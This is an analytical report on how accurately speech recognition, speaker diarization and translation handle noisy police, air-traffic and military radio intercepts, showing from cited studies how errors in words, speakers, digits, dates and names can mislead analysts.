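DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran Robust Automatic Transcription of Speech (RATS), a three-year programme on bad radio audio. Despite the name, none of its four tasks required a full transcript. *The RATS Collection* (Graff, Walker and colleagues, 2014) lists them as finding speech, identifying the language, identifying the speaker and spotting keywords. The languages were Levantine Arabic, Farsi, Urdu, Pashto and Dari.

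Walker and Strassel made the RATS data by transmitting clean recordings over eight radio channels with different kinds of distortion and recording what came out (*The RATS Radio Traffic Collection System*, 2012). A person can then transcribe the clean original to provide the reference text for radio audio that may be too damaged to transcribe. For keyword spotting, this process turned about 400 hours of Arabic and Farsi telephone conversations into 3,100 hours of radio audio, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *RATS Keyword Spotting* (2017).

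Keyword spotting carries less risk of invented content than transcription. The program searches the audio for words on a list, so it can flag a word nobody said but can't make up a whole sentence. A linguist can then listen to the passages it flagged.

RATS also measured how often speech detectors mistook noise for speech. *RATS Low Speech Density Data (LSDD) Corpus* (Strassel, Walker and Jones, 2024) contains recordings with little speech, which DARPA's contractors used for this measurement. The mistake matters more when the audio then goes to a recogniser like Whisper, which may turn the noise into words. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held an open evaluation of speech detection in 2016 (cited in *A Database for Research on Detection and Enhancement of Speech*, 2021).

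DARPA tested the RATS systems on operational data too, but in a closed evaluation.

### Police radio

Police radio is one of the closest public substitutes for tactical radio because its transmissions are short and noisy and officers use codes. In *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024), Srivastava, Chou and colleagues collected 62,080 transmissions from Chicago, about 46 hours of audio, and had people transcribe them. They then ran several designs of speech recogniser on the same audio and measured each kind of error as a percentage of the words in the reference text.

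| Recogniser | Substituted | Deleted | Inserted | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 26.2 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 51.4 |
| CTC | 29.5 | 16.6 | 5.5 | 51.6 |
| Transducer | 19.9 | 28.1 | 2.8 | 50.8 |
| CTC, further trained on Chicago police radio | 13.8 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 27.0 |

The first three systems have almost the same word error rate, so a service choosing by that measure alone would have little reason to prefer one. But an analyst would receive very different transcripts from them. Whisper added one word for every seven spoken, while the transducer left out more than a quarter of the words, as their designs suggest they would.

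Inserted words are only a rough measure of invented text. Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* that a newer recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, transcribed the code "ten four" as "i am looking for". All four words are false, but the formula counts only two as insertions and the other two as substitutions. The same recogniser turned "935" into "nice to meet you" and "charlie 22" into "are they playing too". These phrases roughly follow the sound, so they are not entirely invented, but a reader would mistake a unit's call sign for small talk.

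People also struggle with this audio. When two people transcribed the same Chicago recording, the word error rate between the professional's transcript and the other was typically 25.9 percent. Transcribers marked something as unintelligible in about 13 percent of transmissions. Whisper and the other ready-made recognisers had no marker for unintelligible speech in their vocabulary. Srivastava and colleagues also built models that had one, but these often output it in place of words the transcribers had understood, such as "four".

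More recent results are better but still poor. Chaparala and colleagues report word error rates of 36.1 percent in Baltimore and 34.4 percent in Chicago for Qwen3-ASR, and 36.9 and 43.5 percent for Whisper large-v3. They first converted "ten four", "10-4" and "104" to a common form. Without this, Qwen3-ASR's Baltimore rate was 67.5 percent, so much of the difference between published figures may come from how studies treat numbers.

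Further training helps, but the improvement may not carry over to another radio network. The recogniser adapted to Chicago did nearly as well in two police zones that were not in its training data. But when Chaparala's team trained Whisper on human transcripts from Baltimore, the model did worse in Chicago than before. Training on Chicago data helped slightly in Baltimore. A service that adapts a recogniser to one brigade's traffic would have to test it again on another brigade's.

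An intelligence service would also need transcripts to train on, which are hard to get without linguists. Chaparala and colleagues tried training Qwen3-ASR on its own output, after using a language model to remove transcripts that seemed implausible for police radio. This lowered the error rate to 35.0 percent in Baltimore and 30.5 percent in Chicago. When they repeated the process on the Baltimore audio, the language model accepted more transcripts each time, and the error rate among those it accepted rose from 33.4 to 36.6 percent over three rounds. They suggest that the output may have become more plausible without becoming more accurate.

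The words that speech recognition misses are often the ones an analyst would search for. In *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that an older Whisper model wrote "10", "4", "9" and "adam", all parts of police codes, much less often than people had said them. Those numbers were still among the most frequently missed words after further training.

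They propose correcting the counts with a sample that people have transcribed:

corrected rate = software's rate + (human rate − software's rate in the sample)

Suppose the software finds "depot" 20 times per 1,000 calls, both overall and in a random sample that linguists check. If the linguists find 50 mentions per 1,000 in that sample, the corrected overall rate is 50. Molloy and colleagues tested this correction on Baltimore recordings, a fifth of them transcribed by hand. It gave a valid margin of error (a range that contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time) for 56.2 percent of police keywords, against 43.0 percent for the software alone and 27.2 percent for the human sample alone. The method still failed for more than four in ten keywords, and it corrects only the total, so an analyst can't use it to find which calls mentioned the depot.

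### Air-traffic and military radio

Error rates are lower for air-traffic control, where pilots and controllers use standard phrases. *ASTRA* (2026) cites error rates of 24.03 percent for ordinary Whisper and 16.74 percent for a version trained on air-traffic speech, both on ATCO2, a collection of real airport radio. The trained version had an error rate of only 1.19 percent on ATCOSIM, which comes from a simulator. *ATCCaps* (2026) reports error rates of 14.85 and 20.02 percent for another adapted version of Whisper on two sets of recordings. Many of the remaining errors were in call signs and place names.

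In a study from the Republic of Singapore Air Force, *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025), Wee, Wong and colleagues trained Whisper on recordings from an internal repository and reached a word error rate of 9.82 percent on English with Southeast Asian accents. They suggest using such systems for surveillance, so that staff can read several channels at once and depend less on scarce language experts.

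Those figures are probably a best case for intercepts. The air force had transcripts of its own kind of traffic to train on, and its speakers used English and standard phrases. An enemy supplies no transcripts and may change its code words at any time.

Short transmissions also affect voice detector settings. *V2TATC* (2026) lowered the Silero detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 for air-traffic audio, accepted speech as short as 50 milliseconds, and kept an extra 800 milliseconds on either side. These settings should prevent clipped words but also let more noise through to Whisper.

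### Removing noise first

Removing noise from a recording often makes current speech recognisers less accurate, though it may well help a person listening. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) tested this on medical speech. In the worst case, with a steady hiss added, noise removal raised the semantic word error rate of Google's Gemini from 11 to 58 percent. The damage was smaller with other kinds of noise. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) found a similar effect with Whisper on Bengali and English, where a tool called SAM-Audio improved the measured signal quality but made the transcripts worse.

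The medical study offers two explanations. Whisper's training data included plenty of noisy audio, so the cleaning may remove faint cues the model uses. The cleaning may also leave distortions that people don't notice but that were rare in the model's training data.

Both explanations depend on what the recogniser was trained on, so the result could differ for unusual speech. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) studied people whose speech is hard to understand because of a motor disorder. Cleaning the audio helped ordinary Whisper with single words, but did not help generally once the model had been trained on such speakers. Military radio may be similar, since little of it is likely to appear in web training data. But Srivastava and colleagues found only a weak link between estimated audio quality and errors on police radio,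 and doubted that noise removal would help much.

Wee and colleagues cleaned their recordings even though they cite research showing that cleaning can make results worse. The sensible course is to run the recogniser on a sample with and without cleaning, and compare each output with a human transcript.

Some newer tools generate a clean voice instead of subtracting noise. The study of dysarthric speech warns that these tools may confuse similar sounds or add artefacts that resemble speech. A linguist who checks the transcript against the cleaned recording might hear the same false word and approve it. The service therefore needs to keep the original recording and have the linguist check the transcript against that.

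### Russian radio traffic in Ukraine

The best-known account of machine transcription in the war concerns Primer, an American company. Its page *As Russia Plots Its Next Move, an AI Listens to the Chatter* quotes a WIRED article from April 2022. Primer's engineers had adapted their software to collect Russian radio traffic from web feeds, remove noise and music, transcribe and translate the speech, and highlight statements that mattered on the battlefield. They retrained some models to recognise slang for vehicles and weapons. Primer's *A new era of warfare* adds that experts could review the English output to see where the models had performed poorly.

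These are a vendor's descriptions of its product, and they don't establish how accurate it was or whether Ukrainian forces relied on it. In WNYC's *The Role of AI in the Russia-Ukraine War*, an interview with WIRED's reporter, the host noted that it was unclear whether Ukrainian troops had intercepted the traffic. The police and air-traffic studies measured total errors on civilian or friendly speech, so they don't provide a rate of invented text for real intercepts.

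The Los Angeles Times' *Detecting Russian 'carrots' and 'tea bags'* (2024) describes people interpreting intercepts by ear. One of them, a Ukrainian soldier known as Mikhass, heard an order to "brew five Chinese tea bags on 38 orange". After months of listening to such traffic, he knew this meant firing five Chinese-made shells at a particular Ukrainian position. He warned the commander there, which gave the men a few minutes to reach their trenches.

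Software could transcribe every word of that order correctly, and the analyst would still read a sentence about tea. A filter that removes implausible transcripts, like the one Chaparala and colleagues used, might discard that transcript.

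## Attributing words to the wrong speaker

A transcript can have every word right and still mislead an analyst if it attributes a sentence to the wrong speaker. Attribution is determined by diarization, the step that splits a recording by speaker.

### Grouping the voices

For the four-minute call between the two men, the traditional method would work like this:

1. A voice activity detector finds the stretches that contain speech.
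2. A program cuts those stretches into short pieces. In *The Second DISPLACE Challenge* (2024), a contest on multilingual conversations, the baseline system used pieces of 1.5 seconds, each starting a quarter of a second after the one before.
3. A neural network turns each piece into a list of numbers that works as a fingerprint of the voice. Pieces from the same man should produce similar lists.
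4. A clustering program groups similar fingerprints and gives each group a label, such as "speaker A". Unless someone supplies the number of speakers, it has to estimate that too.
5. Another program joins the labels to the recogniser's words by time.

*DiarizationLM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual rule for the last step, which assigns each word to the speaker whose speech overlaps it the longest. A word that overlaps nobody's speech goes to the nearest speaker in time. The recogniser only estimates when each word occurred, so the rule can easily assign words next to a change of speaker to the wrong person.

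Newer systems combine some of these steps. *DiariZen Explained* (Raghav, 2026) describes DiariZen, a leading open system. DiariZen's neural network processes audio in overlapping 16-second windows. It labels each fiftieth of a second as silence, one of four speakers or one of six pairs of speakers, and has no label for three people talking at once. A clustering program then identifies which speakers in different windows are the same person.

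End-to-end systems skip the clustering step. *Nemotron 3 Diarization* (Medennikov, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia model that marks when each of up to eight speakers is talking and numbers them in the order they first speak. Some speech language models also transcribe, writing the speaker labels, times and words as one text. They don't need a separate step to join the words to the labels, but they have to keep track of which speaker is which. In *Speech Language Models for Full-Meeting Speaker Diarization*, Li, Tian and Watanabe (2026) ran such a model on meetings cut into 30-second windows, using it only to label who spoke when. The person labelled "speaker 1" in one window was not necessarily "speaker 1" in the next. The call between the two men would fill eight windows, so their labels could swap up to seven times. In the study, a separate program that linked the voices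 across windows greatly reduced the confusion between speakers.

### From "speaker A" to a name

Diarization only separates the voices. To claim that speaker A is a particular colonel, a service needs either speaker identification, which compares A's voice with recordings of known people, or call metadata, such as the phone number. Metadata identifies a phone, and someone else may be using it. Speaker identification also depends on the diarization, because if the diarization program has put two men's speech under A, the identification program compares that mixture with the colonel's voice.

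Following one man through many calls requires a label that stays the same in all of them. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) proposes a measure of this consistency. Most measures match labels to people separately for each recording, but this one uses a single matching for the whole collection, so a program loses points if it gives the same man a new label in his second call.

Language models can also guess names from the conversation. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Bard a short transcript and a video title, "Tom meets Patrick in the parking lot", and Bard replaced the speaker labels with the right names. One speaker had said "Good morning Patrick", so the other was presumably Patrick. If that greeting had been labeled with the wrong speaker, the names would be swapped. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often such guesses are right. A reader who sees only the name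 can't tell whether it came from a voice match, a phone number or a guess.

### Counting seconds

The standard score adds up the time the program got wrong:

diarization error rate = (missed speech + false speech + confused speech) / total speech

Missed speech is speech the program left out, false speech is noise or silence it marked as speech, and confused speech is speech it attributed to the wrong person. Suppose a recording contains 600 seconds of speech, and the program misses 30 seconds, adds 12 and confuses 48. The error rate is (30 + 12 + 48) / 600, or 15 percent.

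The program attributes 8 percent of the speech to the wrong speaker. That speech might be small talk, or it might include a four-second order. If misattributing that order were the program's only mistake, its error rate would be 0.7 percent.

Some evaluations also ignore mistakes close to a change of speaker, often within a quarter of a second. If that tolerance applies on both sides of each change, a half-second "no" isn't scored at all.

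The error rate also doesn't reliably show whether the program has invented a speaker. Medennikov and colleagues trained their model with a penalty for "phantom speakers", labels that correspond to nobody. When they removed the penalty, the error rate at the shortest delay they tested barely changed, from 12.06 to 12.15 percent, but the average error in the number of speakers rose from 0.27 to 0.49 per recording. An analyst might mistake a phantom speaker for a third person on the call.

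### A question becomes an order

In Russian, a bare infinitive such as *otkryt ogon* ("to open fire") can be an order or a request for permission, depending on the tone and the speaker. In this made-up exchange, A is the commander and B asks whether he should fire.

| Words | Meaning | Speaker | Label in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| *kolonna u mosta* | The column is at the bridge | A | A |
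| *otkryt ogon* | Shall I open fire? | B | A |
| *perezvonyu* | I'll call back | A | A |

B's question lasts about a second, and the clustering program groups it with A's speech before and after it. If the recogniser also leaves out the question mark, the English will probably read "The column is at the bridge. Open fire. I'll call back." The transcript then shows A ordering an attack when he had put off the decision.

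The word error rate is zero because all six Russian words are right. Concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER) does count the misattribution. It joins all the words under each label, tries every way of matching labels to real speakers, and keeps the matching with the fewest word errors. Here A has two extra words and B is missing two, which makes four errors in six words, or 67 percent.

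A misplaced word therefore usually counts as two errors. When Wang and colleagues combined correct transcripts of telephone calls with machine-made speaker labels, 2.81 percent of the words had the wrong speaker and the cpWER was 5.19 percent. *SoulX-Transcriber* (2026) uses the gap between cpWER and ordinary word error rate to measure speaker mistakes alone. *MeetEval* (2023) introduced tcpWER, a stricter version of cpWER that counts a word as correct only if its timing is also plausible.

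### Current error rates

Medennikov and colleagues, who tested their own model, report the lowest recent error rates on several standard collections. *TCG CREST System Description for the DISPLACE-M Challenge* (Raghav and Sahidullah, 2026) reports results on Hindi conversations between health workers and local residents. *Toward Conversational Hungarian Speech Recognition* (2025) tests two ready-made systems on Hungarian.

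| Test set | Recordings | Diarization error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALLHOME | Telephone, 2–6 speakers | 9.10% | Medennikov and colleagues |
| DIHARD III | Varied, 1–9 speakers | 12.73% | Medennikov and colleagues |
| AMI | Meetings, one distant microphone | 11.14% | Medennikov and colleagues |
| DISPLACE-M | Hindi, two speakers | 9.21% | Raghav and Sahidullah |
| BEA-Dialogue | Hungarian dialogue | 16.32–18.26% | *Toward Conversational Hungarian Speech Recognition* |

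The Nvidia model was trained on other parts of CALLHOME, DIHARD III and AMI, and the CALLHOME figure includes the quarter-second tolerance. A service using the model on unfamiliar audio will probably see higher error rates. In *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) tested five earlier systems without adapting them and found error rates of 9.9 to 19.9 percent on two-speaker recordings. On telephone calls, the commercial system PyannoteAI's error rate was 8.3 percent in German and 14.3 percent in Spanish.

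An average error rate can obscure very poor results on individual recordings. Raghav and Sahidullah found one recording with an error rate near 50 percent on both systems they compared, and suspected either difficult audio or mistakes in the human annotation. They also tested how much speech detection affects the results. One system's error rate was 8.99 percent when people marked where speech occurred, but 17.37 percent with the Silero detector, which had worked so well at keeping noise away from Whisper, even though these recordings were fairly clean.

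*The Second MLC-SLM Challenge* (Mu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) scored systems jointly on the words they transcribed and the speakers they assigned them to. The recordings were two-person conversations in 14 languages, including Urdu and Turkish, and most were made in quiet rooms. The best system, an end-to-end model, had an error rate of 14.93 percent on a measure based on tcpWER. A cascade came second with 15.41 percent, so neither design has a clear advantage. The ninth-placed system had a rate of 50.23 percent.

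Better speaker labels can matter as much as a better recogniser. Medennikov and colleagues gave one recogniser different speaker labels for the same single-microphone meetings. Its tcpWER was 26.34 percent with the true labels, 31.65 percent with labels from their new model and 51.35 percent with labels from the model it replaced. Speaker labels have much less effect when two people take turns. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (Dhanya E, Meena and colleagues, 2026) reports a word error rate of 18.15 percent and a tcpWER of 18.63 percent for the best recogniser on the Hindi recordings.

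### Short turns, overlap and mono

A short reply contains little of the speaker's voice, so the voice fingerprint taken from it is unreliable. Lanzendörfer and colleagues found that turns under half a second accounted for less than 5 percent of missed-speech errors, and that systems mostly missed the edges of longer turns. A program could still lose many short replies, because they take up so little time that missing them adds little to the total.

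Tuning a system for a lower error rate may remove short replies. Raghav and Sahidullah got their best result by smoothing DiariZen's output over 29 time steps instead of 11, which lowered the error rate on their development recordings from 10.54 to 10.37 percent. At 50 steps per second, the wider filter can erase any burst of sound shorter than about 0.3 seconds, whether it is a cough or a quick "no".

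When two people talk at once, the program has to assign the same moment to both, and their mixed voices make a poor voice fingerprint. DiariZen leaves out overlapping speech when it computes fingerprints. Overlap made up an average of 12.58 percent of the speech in the telephone calls that Lanzendörfer and colleagues used. *LibriConvo* (2025) found that in simulated conversations, the widely used open system pyannote often struggled with heavy overlap or rapid turns, while the end-to-end Sortformer was more consistent.

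A service can avoid much of the problem by storing each end of a telephone call on its own channel. The channel then shows which phone the words came from, and diarization matters only if several people share a phone. Mixing the channels into one mono recording loses that information. Lanzendörfer and colleagues converted all their audio to mono, so their results don't show how much separate channels would have helped. On a radio net, everyone usually shares one frequency, so there may be no separate channels to keep.

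### How invented words get a speaker

Suppose A stops talking, the line hisses for twenty seconds, and the recogniser writes "bring the other weapons too" near the start of the gap. The diarization program has correctly found no speech there. The rule that Wang and colleagues describe assigns each of those words to the nearest speaker, so the transcript attributes the sentence to A. They did not test the rule on invented words, but it has no exception for them. Mu and colleagues report that the second-placed team in their contest used the same rule.

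Other designs can also attribute invented words to a speaker. The baseline system for the Hindi recordings runs diarization first and then passes the labelled stretches to the recogniser, so it assigns noise mistaken for speech to a speaker before transcribing it. An end-to-end model writes the speaker label as part of its text, and can invent a speaker and timestamps along with a sentence.

Where the recogniser and the diarization program work separately, the recogniser may transcribe a word at a time when the diarization program detected no one speaking. The program that joins their outputs could mark such a word "speaker unknown" for a linguist to check. Some of these words would be real, because the recogniser's timing is imprecise.

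### Repairing labels with a language model

Language models can often detect wrong speaker labels from the text. If a transcript gives "how" to one speaker and "are you" to the other, the transcript has probably split one person's question. Wang and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2-S to move misplaced words to the right speaker. On telephone calls from the Fisher collection, the share of words attributed to the wrong speaker fell from 5.32 to 2.37 percent.

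The model can also alter the words. Without the special training, PaLM 2-S often deleted large chunks of the transcript, and the share of words with the wrong speaker rose to 11.96 percent. Wang and colleagues therefore keep every word of the original transcript. Their program aligns the model's text with it and copies over only the speaker labels, so the word error rate stays the same. An analyst who pastes a transcript into a chatbot does not have this protection. Some systems let a language model change words on purpose. The best team on the Hindi recordings used GPT-4.1 to correct the recogniser's errors, particularly in medical terms.

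A model that keeps the words unchanged can still make the speaker labels worse. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report training a newer model, Gemma 4, on both telephone calls and meetings. It improved the labels on the calls, but on four-person AMI meetings the share of words with the wrong speaker rose from 15.68 to 17.61 percent. Ruling out one speaker identifies the other when there are only two, but with four, the text rarely shows which of the remaining three was talking, and the model can't hear the voices. When it relabelled six or more words in a row, it corrected 328 words and mislabelled 1,547 that had been right.

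Accepting only changes of up to five words brought the share down to 14.82 percent, slightly better than no repair. But short changes were risky too. Where Gemma relabelled exactly two words in a row, the length of *otkryt ogon*, it corrected the labels of 138 words and made 109 correct labels wrong.

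## Errors in names, numbers, dates and coordinates

An intercepted message of 100 words might include a grid reference that the speaker reads out digit by digit. If the recogniser gets only one digit wrong, the word error rate is 1 percent, which is better than most published results. Anyone who acts on the message could still end up 10 kilometres from the right place.

### One digit on a map

The military grid reference system divides the map into squares 100 kilometres wide and gives each one a code. Ten digits locate a point within a square. The first five, the easting, are the distance in metres from the western edge, and the last five, the northing, are the distance in metres from the southern edge. The reference 45327 58604 is 45,327 metres east and 58,604 metres north of the square's south-western corner.

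How far a wrong digit moves the point depends on its position:

| Wrong digit in the easting | Transcript | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| First | **5**5327 | 10 km |
| Second | 4**6**327 | 1 km |
| Third | 45**4**27 | 100 m |
| Fourth | 453**3**7 | 10 m |
| Fifth | 4532**8** | 1 m |

The word error rate is the same in every row.

Missing digits can do more damage. An eight-digit reference is also valid but less precise, with four digits for the easting and four for the northing. If the recogniser drops the 5 and the 3 from the easting, a mapping program would split the remaining 42758604 into 4275 and 8604. This moves the point almost 28 kilometres, mostly to the north, even though the recogniser got every digit of the northing right.

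### How often names and numbers go wrong

Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, tested software that negotiates freight prices and counted errors on sums of money separately from errors on all words. Wei and Zhao (2026), in *KeyASRBench*, did the same for key phrases in podcasts and discussions, mostly technical terms and the names of products and organisations. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, studied rare words, including the names of people and companies.

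| Source | Audio | Recogniser | Error on all words | Error on the selected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popoca Moran and colleagues | Spanish, telephone format | Deepgram nova-3 | 6.03% | 13.01% (sums of money) |
| Popoca Moran and colleagues | Spanish, telephone format | GPT-Live | 1.47% | 2.86% (sums of money) |
| Wei and Zhao | English discussions | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.95% | 14.87% (key phrases) |
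| Wei and Zhao | Chinese discussions | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.35% | 33.49% (key phrases) |
| Huber and Waibel | English earnings calls | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 14.51% | 21.59% (rare words) |
| Huber and Waibel | English YouTube clips | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 6.69% | 56.80% (rare words) |

Part of the gap in Wei and Zhao's results comes from their counting rule, which treats a phrase as wrong if any part of it is. A recogniser that misses 5 percent of words at random would get 14 percent of three-word phrases wrong. They also chose many clips because recognisers had made mistakes on them. The seven systems they tested still got between 10.65 and 27.31 percent of the key phrases wrong on a small control set chosen without looking at any recogniser's output.

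The gap is smaller for everyday names. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed English dictation to eleven recognisers. The worst, Deepgram, got 81.4 percent of name words and 91.1 percent of other words right. It was the only recogniser whose gap was clearly larger than chance would explain. Only 183 of the 10,776 words were in names, so the gap added just 0.2 percentage points to Deepgram's word error rate.

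*CV-18 NER* (2026) reports results from a version of Whisper that picks out names and numbers directly from Arabic speech. The model's error rate was 31.2 percent on the first word of a date and 36.8 percent on the first word of an ordinary number.

### How a number changes

The freight study shows that omitting a word can change a number into another plausible one. The carrier says, in Spanish, "I was thinking eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". In 20 of 26 calls, Deepgram's transcript lacked "quinientos" (five hundred), so the carrier seemed to have repeated himself and a reader would have no reason to suspect a mistake. In 12 of the 26 calls the software's reply showed which price it had registered, and in 11 of those it was 18,000. All the calls used the same recording of one man, so they don't show how often this happens.

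Other number errors come from unclear audio. In Russian, nine is *devyat* and ten is *desyat*, and a bad line can hide the consonant that separates them. Context usually helps a recogniser with an unclear word, but in a grid reference almost any digit can follow any other. If static covers a digit completely, a guess will be right only about one time in ten.

The recogniser, or a program after it, then has to turn spoken numbers into digits. A Russian speaker may read the easting 45327 as "forty-five, three hundred twenty-seven". A program that groups the words badly could write 45 300 27, which has seven digits instead of five. Recognisers also differ in how they write numbers. Mansoor and colleagues found that Qwen3-ASR wrote 68 percent of the numbers in their scripts as words where the script had digits, while two AssemblyAI models turned over 40 percent of number words into digits. The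 numbers themselves were correct, but a search for "47" may not find "forty-seven".

Arabic and German put the units before the tens, so 45 is "five and forty". A program that writes the digits in the order they are spoken produces 54. If these are the first two digits of an easting, the swap moves the point 9 kilometres.

Translation adds its own errors. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand (*wan*), so "30 *wan*" is 300,000, and a model that treats *wan* as "thousand" loses a zero. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on Chinese and English business text containing numbers. With large units such as "million" and "billion", Llama 3.1 8B had error rates as high as 20 percent. According to *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026), which summarises these results, most models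 averaged just over 90 percent accuracy across all types of number, and the larger Llama 3.1 was worse than the small one at ratios and formulas. Those models are old, and newer ones may do better.

A translator may also convert units without being asked. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from machine-translated test questions. In a Danish version, "2 miles" became "3 km", which is about 200 metres short. A 200-acre piece of land was still 200 acres in one sentence but became 200 hectares in a later one, which is about two and a half times the area.

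### Dates

Iran's calendar and the Islamic lunar calendar both count years from 622, but the Iranian year is solar and the lunar year is about 11 days shorter. The Iranian year 1405 began in March 2026, and the lunar year 1405 began in September 1984. A captured letter dated 1405 could be current or more than 40 years old, and software that converts the date using the wrong calendar will still produce a valid date.

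A program can identify the right calendar and still convert the date incorrectly. Adding 621 to an Iranian year gives the right Western year from the Iranian new year in March until the end of December, but the result is a year too early from 1 January until the next Iranian new year. For example, 20 Dey 1405 is 10 January 2027, but this method puts it in 2026. Lunar dates can also be off by a day, because in some countries the month starts when someone sees the new moon.

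Relative dates depend on when the speaker was talking. "Tomorrow night" in a call from Monday means Tuesday night, but a program that processes the recording on Wednesday without the date of the call may write Thursday. In Urdu, *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and listeners tell which is meant from the verb. If the recogniser loses the verb, the translator has to guess whether an attack happened yesterday or will happen tomorrow.

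### Names

A recogniser may replace a rare name with a more common one that sounds similar, for the same reason that it writes "bridge" for "depot" under static. *Contextual Earnings-22* (Durmus, Cen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an earnings call. The operator introduced Julien Quenouille from Exane, and Deepgram wrote "Julien Dunois, DUMOULIN Rex Hain". It also turned "Johan" into "Jorgen". In an intercept, these wrong names would look like leads to people who had nothing to do with the call.

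Even a name that the recogniser got right can cause trouble when software writes it in the Latin alphabet. Written Arabic normally leaves out short vowels, so the same name can come out as Muhammad, Mohammed or Mohamed. A man whose first name has three common spellings and whose surname has four has twelve versions of his full name, and a search for one may miss the other eleven. Different names can also end up with the same spelling. Ḥāmid and Ḥamīd both often become "Hamid" in English, so two men could be mistaken for one. Keeping the original spelling next to the English one helps with both problems, at least for written documents, but for speech the original spelling is itself the recogniser's guess.

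Translation software can also mistake a name for an ordinary word. Translators who worked on American asylum files found names translated as months, wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns, according to Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, which Business Day (2023) carried on 18 September. The report gives no examples of the names, but Rajab and Ramadan are both men's names and months in the Islamic calendar, and Arabic script has no capital letters to distinguish the name from the month.

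The longer version at TRT World describes a Brazilian asylum seeker who could not read and dictated his application to a translation app while in detention. The app got the names of his city and state wrong. A translator who later helped him believes the first attempts to get him released failed because of such mistakes. He was released in May 2020.

A wrong pronoun can matter just as much. A translator interviewed on OPB said that software had changed the Dari for "I" to "we" in a woman's refugee application. The application then contradicted her first interview, and the judge rejected it. Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* (2023) describes what may be the same case, although it gives her language as Pashto.

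None of this shows how common the errors are. One translator estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40 percent of the Afghan cases he had worked on, but he belonged to a group that provides human translators, and people probably send it the cases that have gone wrong.

### Giving the recogniser a list of names

A service usually knows some of the names it expects to hear, and many recognisers accept a list of them. Some take the list in a written prompt, and others raise the probability of the listed words directly. Either way, the listed names become more likely before the recogniser processes any audio. If a name was 20 times less likely than a similar-sounding one, and listing it makes it 100 times more likely than before, the odds are now 5 to 1 in its favour. When static obscures the speech, the recogniser may therefore write the listed name whether or not anyone said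 it.

Huber and Waibel measured both effects on the same earnings calls. They added a component to Whisper large-v2 that lets it write a listed word in a single step, then varied the list:

| List given to Whisper | Error on rare words | Error on all words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.73% | 13.52% |
| The rare words in the clip | 9.79% | 12.30% |
| The rare words in the clip and 250 others | 11.23% | 13.19% |
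| 250 other words only | 28.98% | 15.99% |

The right list cut the error on rare words almost in half. A list of the wrong words made it much worse than having no list, and most of the added errors were insertions. The wrong list affected another version of the component less, giving an error rate of 21.99 percent. The three newer models that take the list as a prompt were mostly unaffected by wrong words, but the right words helped them less when mixed with 250 others.

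Lists can also help very little. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) gave two commercial models names, biographies and local vocabulary for worn interview cassettes from the 1970s and 1980s. Overall word error rate did not detectably change, though complete phrases from the list were transcribed slightly more accurately. Lists help more when the recogniser uses them well. In *Think Before You Transcribe*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni missed 44.2 percent of names without a list and 10.3 percent with the correct one. They had picked recordings with difficult names, so both figures are probably higher than for ordinary speech.

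Long lists of terms can make the rest of the transcript less accurate. In *LaSR* (2026), a list of 2,000 terms lowered the error on difficult terms from 32.74 to 26.26 percent but raised the overall word error rate from 6.25 to 9.33 percent. A list of 1,000 terms improved both. Durmus and colleagues saw other failures, including a Whisper transcript that repeated the listed company name "Sify" over and over and another that switched from English to Swedish. Even with a list containing only names from the clip, one system changed "Good morning Johan" to "good morning Julien".

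Air-traffic systems can avoid most of these errors because, as *ATCCaps* describes, they can take call signs from radar and flight plans. Such a list is short and nearly always contains the right call sign. An intelligence service's list is more likely to contain people the service is looking for, most of whom won't come up in any given call.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a service has 10,000 calls and a wanted man's name comes up in ten of them. Without a list, the recogniser finds six. With his name on the list, it finds nine but also inserts the name in 0.5 percent of the other calls. The analyst now has 59 calls that appear to mention him, and 50 of them don't. A sensible check would be to run the recogniser with and without the list, and have a linguist listen to the calls where the name appears only when the list is used.

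### What automatic checks can catch

A format check can reject a grid reference with nine digits or a date with 13 as the month, but it can't catch a wrong digit in a correctly formatted reference. It would also have missed the eight-digit reference that was 28 kilometres out.

Checksums work better, but only for numbers that have them. The last digit of a phone's 15-digit IMEI number is calculated from the other 14, so a program can detect any single wrong digit. An IMEI number that the recogniser makes up entirely still has a one in ten chance of passing. International bank account numbers have two check digits, which lower that chance to about one in a hundred. Grid references, telephone numbers, dates and sums of money normally have no checksum.

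A weekday can similarly be used to check a date. If a speaker in 2026 says "Wednesday, 7 October" and the transcript has "Wednesday, 17 October", a calendar shows the mistake, because 17 October is a Saturday that year. This check would not catch an error of exactly one or two weeks.

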